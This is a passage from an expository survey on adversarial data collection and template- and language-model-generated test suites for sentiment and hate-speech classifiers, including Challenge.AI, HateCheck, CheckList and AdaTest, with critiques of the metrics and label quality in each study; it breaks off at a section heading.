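At least five other workers judge every sentence that its writer claims as a win. They say whether it is English and makes sense, then choose its sentiment and category. The majority vote becomes the correct label. The system uses hidden test questions with known answers to identify careless judges and rejects their votes.

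Writers earned 1 cent for taking part, 5 cents for each failure the judges confirmed, and another 5 cents if the sentence belonged to the requested category. Judges earned 1.6 cents per judgement, so the five judgements on each sentence cost 8 cents, almost as much as the 10 cents its writer could earn.

Developers do not want to read every error. One of them explained that nobody minds much when a classifier calls an ambiguous sentence neutral, but that users lose faith in it when it calls a negative sentence positive. Fu and colleagues therefore gave each error a severity score:

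severity = ½ × human agreement + ½ × model confidence

Human agreement is the share of judges who voted with the majority. If three of five judges call a sentence positive, agreement is 0.6. If the classifier calls it negative with a confidence of 0.9, the severity is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. If all five judges called it positive, the severity would be 0.95.

The score is useful for sorting a long list, but it leaves out the developer's main point, which is how serious the error is. Calling a positive sentence negative gets the same score as calling it neutral, if the votes and the confidence are the same. Because the score adds the judges' agreement to the classifier's confidence, a high value for one can also make up for a low value for the other. A sentence that splits the judges three to two can score 0.8 if the classifier is fully confident, the same as a sentence that all five judges agree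 on and the classifier gets wrong with a confidence of 0.6.

### What 555 attempts produced

| | Without aids | With aids |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 66 | 46 |
| Attempts | 262 | 293 |
| Failures that the judges confirmed | 75 | 108 |
| Average time per attempt | 65.4 seconds | 56.4 seconds |

In all, 112 workers made 555 attempts, and the judges confirmed 183 failures. The paper's text at one point calls all 555 sentences failures, but its results table does not support that.

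Workers took about 14% less time per attempt with the aids. Fu and colleagues suggest that editing a sentence is quicker than writing one. If so, the starting sentence helped, but the coloured words may not have. The same workers had both aids, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The average worker succeeded in about 38% of attempts with or without the aids. Across all workers' attempts combined, however, 29% succeeded without the aids and 37% with them. Both can be true if the workers who made the most attempts without the aids were also the least successful. The aids may have helped persistent workers, or one group may have happened to include a few prolific workers who were better at the task. It is hard to tell with so few workers.

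Only 67 of the 183 confirmed failures belonged to the requested categories, 44 to mixed sentiment and 23 to subtle cues. The other 116 were questions, other kinds of sentence, or sentences whose category the judges could not agree on. Writers needed about eight attempts to produce one failure in a requested category, even though they earned twice as much for those.

### The "robustness" ratio

For each category, the developers' screen also shows a figure that Fu and colleagues call robustness. It is the number of confirmed failures in the category divided by the number of all confirmed failures. For mixed sentiment that is 44/183, or 24%, and for subtle cues 23/183, or 13%. (The paper gives about 16% for subtle cues and says this is the higher of the two, which contradicts its own counts.)

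The ratio does not measure robustness, because it leaves out the sentences that the classifier got right. Suppose workers write 100 mixed-sentiment sentences and 100 others. A classifier that gets 10 of each wrong has a ratio of 50%, and so does one that gets 90 of each wrong. The ratio also rises if the developers ask for more sentences of one kind. If anything, a high ratio is a bad sign for the classifier, so the name is misleading.

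Failures per attempt would be more informative. Workers made 306 attempts at mixed sentiment and 249 at subtle cues, so the rates are about 14% and 9% if each failure came from a worker who was trying for that category. Even these rates depend on the workers' skill and patience.

### Errors without successes

In a second round of interviews, the developers explored the errors on a screen that showed a bar chart of severity by category, a cloud of the words that had influenced the classifier, and the sentences themselves. One saw that most errors on questions were severe, and proposed giving the classifier a feature that detects questions. Another read the severe errors in the mixed-sentiment category and decided that some of the sentences were not mixed, arguing that the second half of a sentence with "but" carries the meaning. He searched the errors for "however", found none, and wanted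 to request more sentences with such words. One batch of errors should lead to a more precise request in this way.

A third developer noticed that "he" appeared in eight errors, four of them negative, and that the classifier seemed to treat "he" as a negative word. A fourth found two errors that mentioned Trump but pointed out that she could not tell whether the classifier was biased, because she saw only the errors. If workers had written two sentences with the name, the classifier failed on both, but if they had written 200, it failed on 1% of them. The third developer's conclusion about "he" has the same flaw.

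Fu and colleagues accept the objection and recommend keeping the sentences that the classifier got right. That would give the missing denominator, but only for sentences by people who were trying to cause errors. To test a suspicion about one word, a developer would do better to swap "he" and "she" in ordinary sentences and compare the predictions. The researchers also note that searching existing text for sentences with a particular word may be cheaper than paying people to write them.

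### Four rounds on hate speech

Challenge.AI ran for one round on one classifier. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds on a hate-speech classifier and retrained it after each one. They hired and trained 20 annotators and met with them daily, instead of relying on an anonymous crowd. The four rounds produced 41,255 short texts, 54% of them hateful.

The first classifier was a RoBERTa network trained on 11 public datasets with 468,928 texts. In round 1 the annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool it. In round 2 they worked from a list of known weaknesses, such as hateful rhetorical questions and harmless uses of swear words. In rounds 3 and 4 they looked for inspiration on real hate sites, and in round 4 each annotator focused on one targeted group.

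From round 2 on, half the texts were paired edits. Like the contrast sets described earlier, each one changes an existing text so that its label reverses, for instance by replacing the ethnic group targeted in an attack with "the local council". The annotators did not see the classifier's answers while they wrote these edits.

| Round | Error rate, all texts | Hateful texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
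| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

At first the classifier's worst problem was false alarms, but by the third round it was missed hate. Across rounds 2 to 4, it missed 18% of threats and 46% of animosity, the researchers' term for implicit or subtle abuse.

Part of the fall after round 1 may come from the paired edits, since people who cannot see the classifier's answers are less likely to fool it. But Vidgen and colleagues believe the error rate understates the improvement because their annotators got better at the job. A later experiment on sentence pairs helps separate the classifier's progress from the writers'. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), workers wrote 550 texts per round for 20 rounds. The share that fooled the model stayed roughly constant when the model never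 changed and fell when the researchers kept updating it, so the fall came from the model's progress rather than from workers running out of ideas.

### What retraining achieved

Vidgen and colleagues tested each version of the classifier on held-out texts from all four rounds. The scores are macro F1, as in the Polish tests with random noise.

| Training data | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
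|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 0.448 | 0.544 | 0.661 | 0.609 |
| The same plus round 1 | 0.902 | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.609 |
| The same plus round 2 | 0.914 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| The same plus round 3 | 0.920 | 0.780 | 0.759 | 0.760 |

Training on the round 1 texts doubled the classifier's score on those texts but did not improve its scores on the texts from rounds 3 and 4. The round 2 texts helped much more broadly. A classifier trained on them alone scored 0.749 on round 4, the same as one also trained on round 1 and the public datasets. Round 2 introduced both the paired edits and the list of weaknesses, so either could explain the improvement. Adding the round 3 texts brought very little further improvement.

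Results were similar on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short test cases, each written to check one ability, such as recognising a denial of a hateful claim. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. After the first retraining, though, the classifier got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the non-hateful ones, down from before. A developer who had stopped there and checked only for missed hate would have released a classifier that flagged too much non-hateful text.

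The 95% probably overstates the classifier's performance, because the weaknesses listed for round 2 are much the same as those HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues also found 21 texts in their data that matched HateCheck cases except for capitals and punctuation.

Six years later, the dataset is still difficult for small classifiers but much less so for the best language models. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, report a macro F1 of 0.897 for GPT-6 Sol, which had no training for the task, and 0.803 for DistilBERT trained on the dataset. DistilBERT trained on ordinary social media comments scored 0.429. On HateCheck, DistilBERT scored 0.845 when trained on Vidgen and colleagues' texts and 0.273 when trained on ordinary comments, so training a small classifier on texts written to fool another one also helps it with a different set of hard cases.

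Paschalides and colleagues also found that the official split separated many paired edits from their originals, with one text in the training set and the other in the test set. They removed 14.7% of the training texts to fix this. Earlier scores on the official split could be too high or too low, because a near-copy with the opposite label can help a classifier or mislead it. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split when collecting paired edits avoids this problem.

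### Giving annotators something to work from

Inventing texts is slow, and people repeat themselves. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) tried three ways to help annotators while building GAHD, a German hate-speech dataset of 10,996 texts. Annotators had no support in round 1. In round 2, the researchers machine-translated Vidgen and colleagues' English texts and kept those the German classifier appeared to get wrong. Annotators then accepted or rejected them. In round 3, the researchers ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers. Newspapers rarely print hate speech, so almost all of the 8,056 sentences it flagged were likely to be false alarms. Annotators checked these sentences, starting with those the classifier had flagged with the highest confidence. In round 4, annotators edited difficult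 texts from earlier rounds to reverse their label.

To compare the rounds fairly, the researchers added 800 texts from each one to the classifier's original training data and measured the change in accuracy on a German version of HateCheck. Without the added texts, accuracy was 76.8%.

| Source of the 800 texts | Hateful texts in the source | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, free writing | 46% | +2.8 points |
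| Round 2, mainly translations | 74% | +1.2 points |
| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Round 4, mainly edits that reverse the label | 39% | +1.3 points |
| All four rounds mixed | 42% | +9.8 points |

The mixture did far better than any single round, partly because rounds 2 and 3 each pushed the classifier towards one label. Accuracy on neutral statements that mention a protected group started at 36%. It fell by 31 points with the translations, which are mostly hateful, and rose by 45 with the newspaper sentences, which almost never are. On implicit insults, the translations raised accuracy by 23 points and the newspaper sentences lowered it by 31. A mixture avoids both problems. But balance cannot be the whole reason for the improvement, because the freely written texts were also balanced and added only 2.8 points, so variety seems to matter too.

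Training the classifier on the full GAHD training set raised its macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on both GAHD and HateCheck, but lowered it slightly on the ordinary web texts it was first trained on.

The newspaper round takes a source in which one label is very rare and treats every prediction of that label as a probable error, a method that should work for many classifiers. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) did something similar for sentiment. It collected sentences from one-star restaurant and business reviews that its classifier called positive, and sentences from five-star reviews that it called negative. These made up half of a first batch, and judges found that the classifier had mislabelled 47% of the whole batch. Crowd workers then tried to write sentences that would fool an improved version, and succeeded 19% of the time. The improved classifier was harder to fool, so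 the comparison isn't quite fair to the writers, but searching existing text is still a good first step. A limitation of using newspapers is that they reveal many false alarms but almost no hate that the classifier missed.

### Writers' habits

People who find a trick that works tend to reuse it. In round 2 of the hate-speech project, annotators wrote many texts from a single template, a group's name followed by "are" and something unpleasant, and changed only the group. This was sensible, since it covered many groups and exploited a weakness they knew about. But a classifier quickly learns a template, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates.

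Potts and colleagues saw the same in sentiment. Many workers realised they could attribute an opinion to somebody else and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and dozens of sentences follow that pattern. When workers started from a real review sentence, their texts were longer, used a wider vocabulary, and were more like the sentences in real reviews. The researchers dropped the empty box after a pilot. These results are a better argument for Challenge.AI's starting sentences than the nine seconds they may have saved.

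Annotators' writing habits can also make a classifier look better than it is. Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier did well on round 2 when the same people had written the training and test texts. When they held out some annotators' texts for testing, performance fell substantially, because the classifier had partly learned how ten particular people write. In the final dataset, about half of each test set comes from annotators who wrote nothing in the training set, and every text includes its annotator's identifier so that others can check for the effect.

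Advice on how to fool a model efficiently can reduce the variety of failures that people collect. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing questions to defeat a question-answering model. They noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they asked for "the full location" of a story, and they recommend that annotators keep a list of strategies that work. Such a list will raise the success rate, but it will also fill the dataset with a few kinds of error. Ten failures of different kinds are more useful to a developer who wants to know where a classifier fails than a hundred of the same kind.

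### Dependence on one classifier

Writers who see a classifier's answers adapt to that classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked one group of crowd workers to write offensive messages and another to write offensive messages that a classifier would consider safe. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the first group's messages, compared with 2.6% of the second group's in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The classifier already caught swearing, so the second group instead used negation, figurative language, and references that require some world knowledge.

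That is what a tester wants when looking for blind spots. But a test set built this way contains hardly any plain abuse, so it also needs ordinary texts to show whether a retrained classifier still catches plain abuse.

Some of the failures that people collect are specific to one training run. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions that a question-answering model got wrong, then retrained the same kind of model on the same data from a different random starting point. The retrained BERT gave exactly the right answer to about 20% of the questions the original had gotten wrong, and the retrained RoBERTa to 16%. Before drawing conclusions, developers could run their collected failures through two or three retrained copies of their classifier and look first at those that every copy gets wrong. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models during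 collection.

Collected failures also become outdated as models improve. After training on all the data from the project, RoBERTa correctly answered 60% of the questions that an older model, BiDAF, had got wrong. People answered about 63% correctly, so those questions were no longer much of a test. They were still useful for training, though. Training RoBERTa on questions written to make BiDAF fail helped it with questions written to make RoBERTa fail nearly as much as training it on questions of the second kind.

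### Disagreement over labels

A claimed failure is only as reliable as the label that contradicts the classifier, and people trying to write difficult texts tend to produce ones near the boundary between labels. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement among their validators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.82 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Over the same rounds, the share of hateful texts that counted as animosity rose from 15% to 29%, and people disagree more about subtle abuse. Experts settled nearly a thousand cases in each of the last two rounds.

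The German team found three main causes for the 208 disagreements in its first round. Annotators differed over whether migrants from any country, France for example, count as a protected group. Some texts quoted hate speech without showing what the writer thought of it. Others called for violence without saying against whom. These disagreements came from gaps in the definition rather than from misreading the texts, and Goldzycher and colleagues rewrote their guidelines to close those gaps. Developers can therefore learn about their labelling rules from disputed failures, even when they learn nothing about the classifier.

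Agreement in GAHD was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.99 for the texts that annotators wrote. But the researchers had told annotators to write texts that were clearly hateful or clearly not, so the dataset provides little evidence about borderline cases. In a small team, one annotator can also strongly affect the labels. In the newspaper round, an expert disagreed with 40 of the 87 labels marking sentences as hateful, and those 40 labels came from a single annotator.

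Sentiment labels pose a similar problem. Challenge.AI tested mixed sentiment on a classifier that has no label for it, so none of the classifier's three answers is clearly right for an evenly balanced sentence. Potts and colleagues let their judges choose "mixed" as a fourth option. A majority chose it for 3,334 of the 18,535 training sentences (18%) from their writing round, and they did not count these as classifier errors. Under the same rule, some of the 44 mixed-sentiment failures in Challenge.AI would probably not have counted as errors either.

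Giving a modern classifier the written definition does not settle such cases. Paschalides and colleagues tested several recent models with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition clearly improved agreement with the dataset's labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and clearly reduced it in another 8. For some models, it changed more than a fifth of the individual predictions.

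### What the texts cost

Challenge.AI was cheap because it paid very little. At the stated rates, the writers earned about $14 in total for roughly nine hours of writing, or about $1.50 an hour. Vidgen and colleagues paid £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, over a four-month project. Goldzycher and colleagues hired seven people for 30 hours each and two more for the last round. These few hours were enough for 11,000 texts because about two thirds were translations or newspaper sentences that annotators only had to check. The researchers also spent their own time as expert judges.

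Question-answering projects give the clearest figures for the money and time each success takes. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each, including worker training and checking. Two years later Romero Diaz and colleagues, who all had postgraduate degrees in the subject, needed about 26 minutes for each question that a stronger model answered incorrectly. Working in pairs took 46 minutes of combined time per success, and working in threes took 74, partly because they debated what the model would do. They also thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and would probably be of little use in practice.

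Failures take more attempts to find as models improve, and they also get harder to check. In Bartolo and colleagues' project, workers beat the weakest model in 59% of attempts and the strongest in 44%, while the share of test questions that other people could answer fell from 88% to 83%.

Language models can reduce how much people have to write. According to Goldzycher and colleagues, model-generated suggestions, as in *Models in the Loop* (2021), can make annotators faster and more successful. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) trained a generator to imitate human attacks on a model that compares sentences. With about 1,000 human examples, the generator's output made the model more robust to later human attacks, but with fewer than 500, the gains did not carry over to those attacks. A developer with a small budget might therefore aim for a thousand varied texts.

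### Texts from people who really want to evade a classifier

A company that already runs a moderation system can collect messages from people who try to evade it, instead of paying writers to imitate them. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes a content moderation model and a test built from real evasive messages, in categories such as spam, fraud, pornography and abuse. The people who wrote them had replaced words with others that sound the same, split characters into their parts, inserted symbols or used code words. Five professional moderators labelled the messages. Two reviewed each one independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. A program then made further variants of the messages.

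Such texts do not depend on what an annotator thinks of, and there is no doubt that a real user would write them. But a language model helped to choose the messages, keeping those with clear signs of disguise. The moderators may never see disguises that the model does not recognise, which are the ones a developer most needs to see. If the moderators also reviewed a random sample of the rejected messages, their labels would show how many the model misses.

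## Building test suites from templates and language models

Once a developer can describe a weakness, a program can turn the description into hundreds of test cases without the need for many writers. In the simplest approach, the developer writes a sentence with gaps and the program fills them from lists of words. Newer systems have a language model write the sentences. Both approaches make texts easy to produce, but every text still needs a correct label.

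### CheckList's grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs for chosen inputs without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is a linguistic capability, such as vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events or robustness to typos. The columns are three types of test:

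| Test type | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "This was a good flight" | Any label except "positive" |
| Invariance | Change "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet to an airline | The label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1 |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to the tweet | The sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 |

Only the minimum functionality test needs labelled texts. The other two compare a classifier's predictions before and after an edit, so a tester can run them on unlabelled text. But a classifier can pass an invariance test even when both predictions are wrong, for example if it labels an angry tweet positive before and after the city name in the tweet is changed.

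### One template and its failure rate

One of CheckList's negation templates is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The program has a list of words or phrases for each slot and makes a sentence from every combination. With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), it makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. The person who wrote the template labels all 12 negative at once.

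Suppose a classifier gets the six sentences with "didn't" right but calls five of the six with "can't say I" positive. The failure rate is 5/12, or 42%. If the tester adds "did not" to the list and the classifier handles it as well as "didn't", the rate drops to 5/18, or 28%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A failure rate from a template therefore helps to locate a weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter the error. Here the separate rates for the two original negations (0% and 83%) are more useful than either overall rate.

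Google's sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the cases from this template in late 2019. Other negation tests were harder. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon each failed at least 90% of the time, and a BERT classifier failed 84.8% of the time. The same BERT classifier correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with negation in its ordinary test set, so that score did not reveal the problem.

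Some failures are due more to the test than to the classifier. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels. Template labels can also be wrong. In the paper's examples, "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." has the expected label "negative", presumably a misprint. The same error in a template would mislabel every sentence made from it. The paper gives no error rate for its labels.

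### What the two user studies measured

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already had its own tests for negation and emojis, and had fixed many bugs reported by customers. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. The team found many bugs it had not known about. It also thought of tests the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good". These results show that the method is useful, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs the team found or compare the session with five hours of its usual testing, so we can't tell how much the method adds.

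In the second study, eighteen people with experience in natural language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. A third of them were a control group with no help, a third had a list of capabilities, and a third had both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
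| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list and the templates wrote more than twice as many tests as people with no help, and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain came from the list alone. The templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added only 0.7 bugs per person, which is too small a difference to rely on with six people per group. In this study, deciding what to test was a bigger obstacle than producing enough sentences.

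### HateCheck

*HateCheck*, the suite Vidgen and colleagues used to measure their retrained classifiers, applies the same method to hate speech. To decide what to test, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote hateful posts to condemn them, so the suite includes a test for this error.

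The researchers started with 59 possible tests and kept 29. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover harmless texts that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Most of the cases come from 460 templates. Many templates have a gap for the name of a group, so the same sentence can test how a classifier treats each of seven groups. One BERT classifier got 35% of these sentences right when they were about women and 69% to 74% when they were about the other groups. Perspective, a moderation model from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases in December 2020, but it correctly classified only 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

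HateCheck's labels are the most carefully checked of any suite in this section. Five trained annotators labelled each of the original 3,901 cases, and at least four of them agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases along with everything made from the same templates, 173 cases in all. The labels are reliable partly because the suite leaves out topics such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. The cases are also short, averaging nine words, and simpler than most real posts.

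Adapting such a suite to another language takes more than translating its sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

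### AdaTest's loop of proposals and checks

A template varies only the words in its gaps. Microsoft's sentiment service had failed just 4% of the cases in a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences. Testers later found that it labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral. They found this with AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. It works in rounds:

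1. The tester starts a topic with a few tests, for example statements about immigration that the classifier should not call negative.
2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt for GPT-3. It tends to put those closest to failing, or already failing, at the end, where they have the most influence.
3. GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar tests. The program runs them on the target classifier and sorts them by how badly they fail.
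4. The tester reads the top few, rejects invalid ones and files the rest under a topic. The accepted tests can go into the next prompt.

In one session, the tests started with "This is not good", which the classifier gave a probability of 0 of being positive. The probability rose to 0.28 for a remark about pizza, 0.60 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". This process resembles the greedy searches described earlier, except that each step produces a new sentence instead of changing a word, and a person checks validity along the way.

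A person has to review the tests because sorting by failure also brings tests whose expected labels are wrong to the top. For example, GPT-3 proposed "I am tired of being silenced" as a sentence that should not count as negative. The classifier reasonably labeled it negative, so the program listed it as a failure and the tester had to throw it out.

Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten experts use both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In another study, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would classify as toxic. They found about ten times as many with AdaTest as by typing their own sentences and watching the predictions. But they always used AdaTest second, and the researchers estimate that practice could account for a factor of up to 2.5,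 which would leave a fourfold gain.

In the same study, participants wrote statements for their own political side and, by role-playing, for the other side. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements attributed to their side. They accepted statements by real members of their side about twice as often as those by people pretending to be members. This is some evidence that a tester who accepts or rejects cases about a group they don't know well may get many of the labels wrong.

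### Repairing and testing again

AdaTest also has an outer loop in which the developer trains the classifier on the failing tests and then looks for new failures. In one example, a sentiment classifier learned to label neutral statements about immigration correctly but then also labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The tester finds such side effects in the next round and adds them to the training data. Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped when failures became hard to find, after about four rounds and 56 tests per sentiment topic.

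Training with AdaTest on six topics raised the classifier's accuracy on sentences from Potts and colleagues' DynaSent from 62.0% to 67.0%. Training on CheckList cases for the same topics raised it only to 63.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set fell from 76.8% to 75.8% after the AdaTest training, a change within the margin of error.

A company team tried the method on a model that finds tasks in emails and meeting notes. Two people tested the model for an hour, and one of them spent about three more hours fixing it. On two new datasets, its F1 scores rose to about 77, compared with 66 after the team's earlier attempt to generate training data with GPT-3. Both attempts used GPT-3, so the gain seems to come from the repeated testing.

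### Suites written mostly by language models

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) brings people in later than AdaTest, which needs a person in every round. The language model Llama 2 writes 100,000 sentences, each starting from five words taken from a real review. Llama 2 and the target classifier then label them, and the program selects the 10,000 sentences on which the two models' probabilities differ most. People look for patterns in these sentences and turn each pattern into a template with a label.

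Zhao and colleagues' method produced 12 patterns for sentiment. A RoBERTa classifier with 92.4% accuracy on a standard test set correctly classified only 10.17% of sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." DistilBERT misclassified every sentence like "I was blown away by this book", while RoBERTa got 98.8% of them right. The people who write the templates supply the labels, and the method uses Llama 2's answers only to decide what people should read. Some labels are debatable because the task allows only two. For example, "I don't think this book is awful" counts as positive, although many readers would call it neutral at best.

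*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for 24 of HateCheck's 29 tests. Each prompt specifies the kind of message to write, and this determines the label. A second model then checks that each message fits the prompt. If a message should negate a hateful statement, the model checks that it contains a negation. The program then removes the negation, and the model checks that the remaining text is hateful. These checks reduced the set from 5,874 messages to 4,731.

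Three people judged each of 951 messages from before the filtering. Their verdict matched the intended label for 91.5% of these messages, and for 92.7% of those that passed the filter. An expert found that 88.6% of the messages that passed also tested what they were supposed to test. The filter removed a fifth of all the messages, but about 7% of the checked messages that passed still had a doubtful label. For example, the suite labels a call to eradicate all heterosexuals as non-hateful, on the grounds that they are not a protected group, even though HateCheck's definition protects people on the basis of sexual orientation.

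As with edited texts, a few wrong labels can produce many false alarms. If 70 of 1,000 cases are mislabelled and the classifier is right about 95% of the texts, the test reports about 47 real errors and 67 false alarms.

*Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sorts Amazon reviews into five groups by topic and picks ten representative reviews from each. Llama 2 then writes roughly four one-sentence reviews based on each of these. It also labels each new sentence, and a person checks the result, because the original review's label may not fit. For example, a negative review that says "the toy has good quality, but the price is too high" can produce a sentence that only praises the quality.

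The check found ten wrong labels, an error rate of about 1% if the check covered all of the roughly 1,000 original cases. Most of the ten expressed mixed feelings, and the researchers removed them. They also had Llama 2 paraphrase each case five times and assumed that each paraphrase kept the original label.

These tests were hard for simple classifiers but not for BERT. The accuracy of a logistic regression model, which adds up word weights like the invented classifier in earlier sections, fell from 92.8% on real test reviews to 86.4% on the generated cases and 82.4% with paraphrases. BERT scored about 96% on all three. BERT's result is unsurprising because the method picks typical reviews, simplifies them and drops the ambiguous cases, which also makes it less likely to find rare failures.

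### Labels by vote in AutoTestForge

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. A language model writes the templates and their labels, and CheckList's software fills the gaps. Five classifiers then vote on each case. The program drops a case if all five agree with its label, keeps it if three or four agree, and otherwise sends it to GPT-3.5 for correction. It then adds synonyms, demographic details, typos and adversarial edits of the kinds described earlier, and filters the results again.

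AutoTestForge's cases produced an average failure rate of 30.9% on four small sentiment classifiers, compared with 16.0% for CheckList's cases. The comparison is misleading because AutoTestForge deletes easy cases. If a classifier fails on 50 of 1,000 cases and AutoTestForge removes 700 correctly classified cases, the failure rate rises from 5% to 17% with no new failures. AutoTestForge also used two of the four tested classifiers to help choose which cases to keep.

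Wrong labels are a more serious problem. The last filter keeps every case unless all five classifiers vote for its label. If a synonym changes a text's correct label and all five classifiers predict the new one, the case stays in the suite with its old label, and correct predictions are counted as failures. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can turn "delicious food" into "acceptable food", and they limit which synonyms the program can use. But they did not have people measure how many labels were wrong, so it is unclear how many of the extra failures are real.

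### Newer checks on generated tests

Later work puts more effort into filtering out flawed tests, though mainly for chatbots and agents. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses GPT-5-mini to look for errors in generated prompts. It gives the model the code that will grade the answers and tells it to flag anything suspicious, even if that means rejecting good tests. The checker caught 898 of 900 deliberately flawed tests, but the researchers had refined its instructions on those same tests, and planted errors may be easier to notice than accidental ones. For sentiment, there is also no grading code that could determine the right answer.

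*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generates tests for agents that use tools such as email. To prevent errors, it gives the generator a full list of the tools, the format of their data, and five or six example tasks. The equivalent for a text classifier would be the labelling guidelines and some examples of borderline decisions. This information keeps the tests well formed, but people still need to check the labels.

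### Templates, language models and people compared

Writing templates is slow at first. Xing and colleagues cite an estimate that one person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities, and up to two working days for a full suite. A language model can do this in minutes. Crowd writers must be paid for every text. Bartolo and colleagues' project, for example, paid 75 cents per question.

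The order can reverse once checking time is included. If three people each spend 30 seconds on every item, they need about 12 hours in total for HateCheck's 460 templates, but about 118 hours for the 4,731 messages in GPT-HateCheck. A word inserted into an otherwise fine template can change the sentence's meaning, so a tester who reads the templates should also read a sample of the filled-in texts.

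Language models write more varied texts than templates do. GPT-HateCheck scored 0.59 on a 0-to-1 measure of how many four-word sequences a suite's texts share, compared with 0.76 for the template-based HateCheck. The generated messages also included arguments specific to each group, such as the claim that trans people are "against the natural order". They exposed weaknesses in the classifier HateBERT that the templates had missed, mostly because they expressed hate without slurs. But HateCheck was harder for HateBERT on most of the non-hateful tests, so a developer who used only one suite would miss some failures.

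Measured label error rates range from under 1% for HateCheck's original cases to about 7% for GPT-HateCheck. Both are well below the 44% false alarm rate that Huang and colleagues found among automatically edited texts, although that rate covers only cases that the software reported as errors. A bad template can produce hundreds of wrong labels that are easy to fix once somebody notices, whereas a language model's errors are scattered across the suite, so finding them means reading the texts. People also make labelling errors, and Xing and colleagues found inconsistent labels in the test cases from which they took human-written templates.

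None of these methods covers every rare case. A template covers only what its writer thought of. Language models can suggest new subjects, but GPT-3.5 wrote poor examples of reclaimed slurs and of harmless words that resemble slurs, both of which depend on unusual meanings. Jin, Wanner and Shvets suggest that people may have to write these. They also found that Llama 2 tended not to write hateful messages, which limits its use for testing moderation systems. For a dialect or a community's slang, the best source is probably people who use it.

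### When the generator shares the target's blind spots

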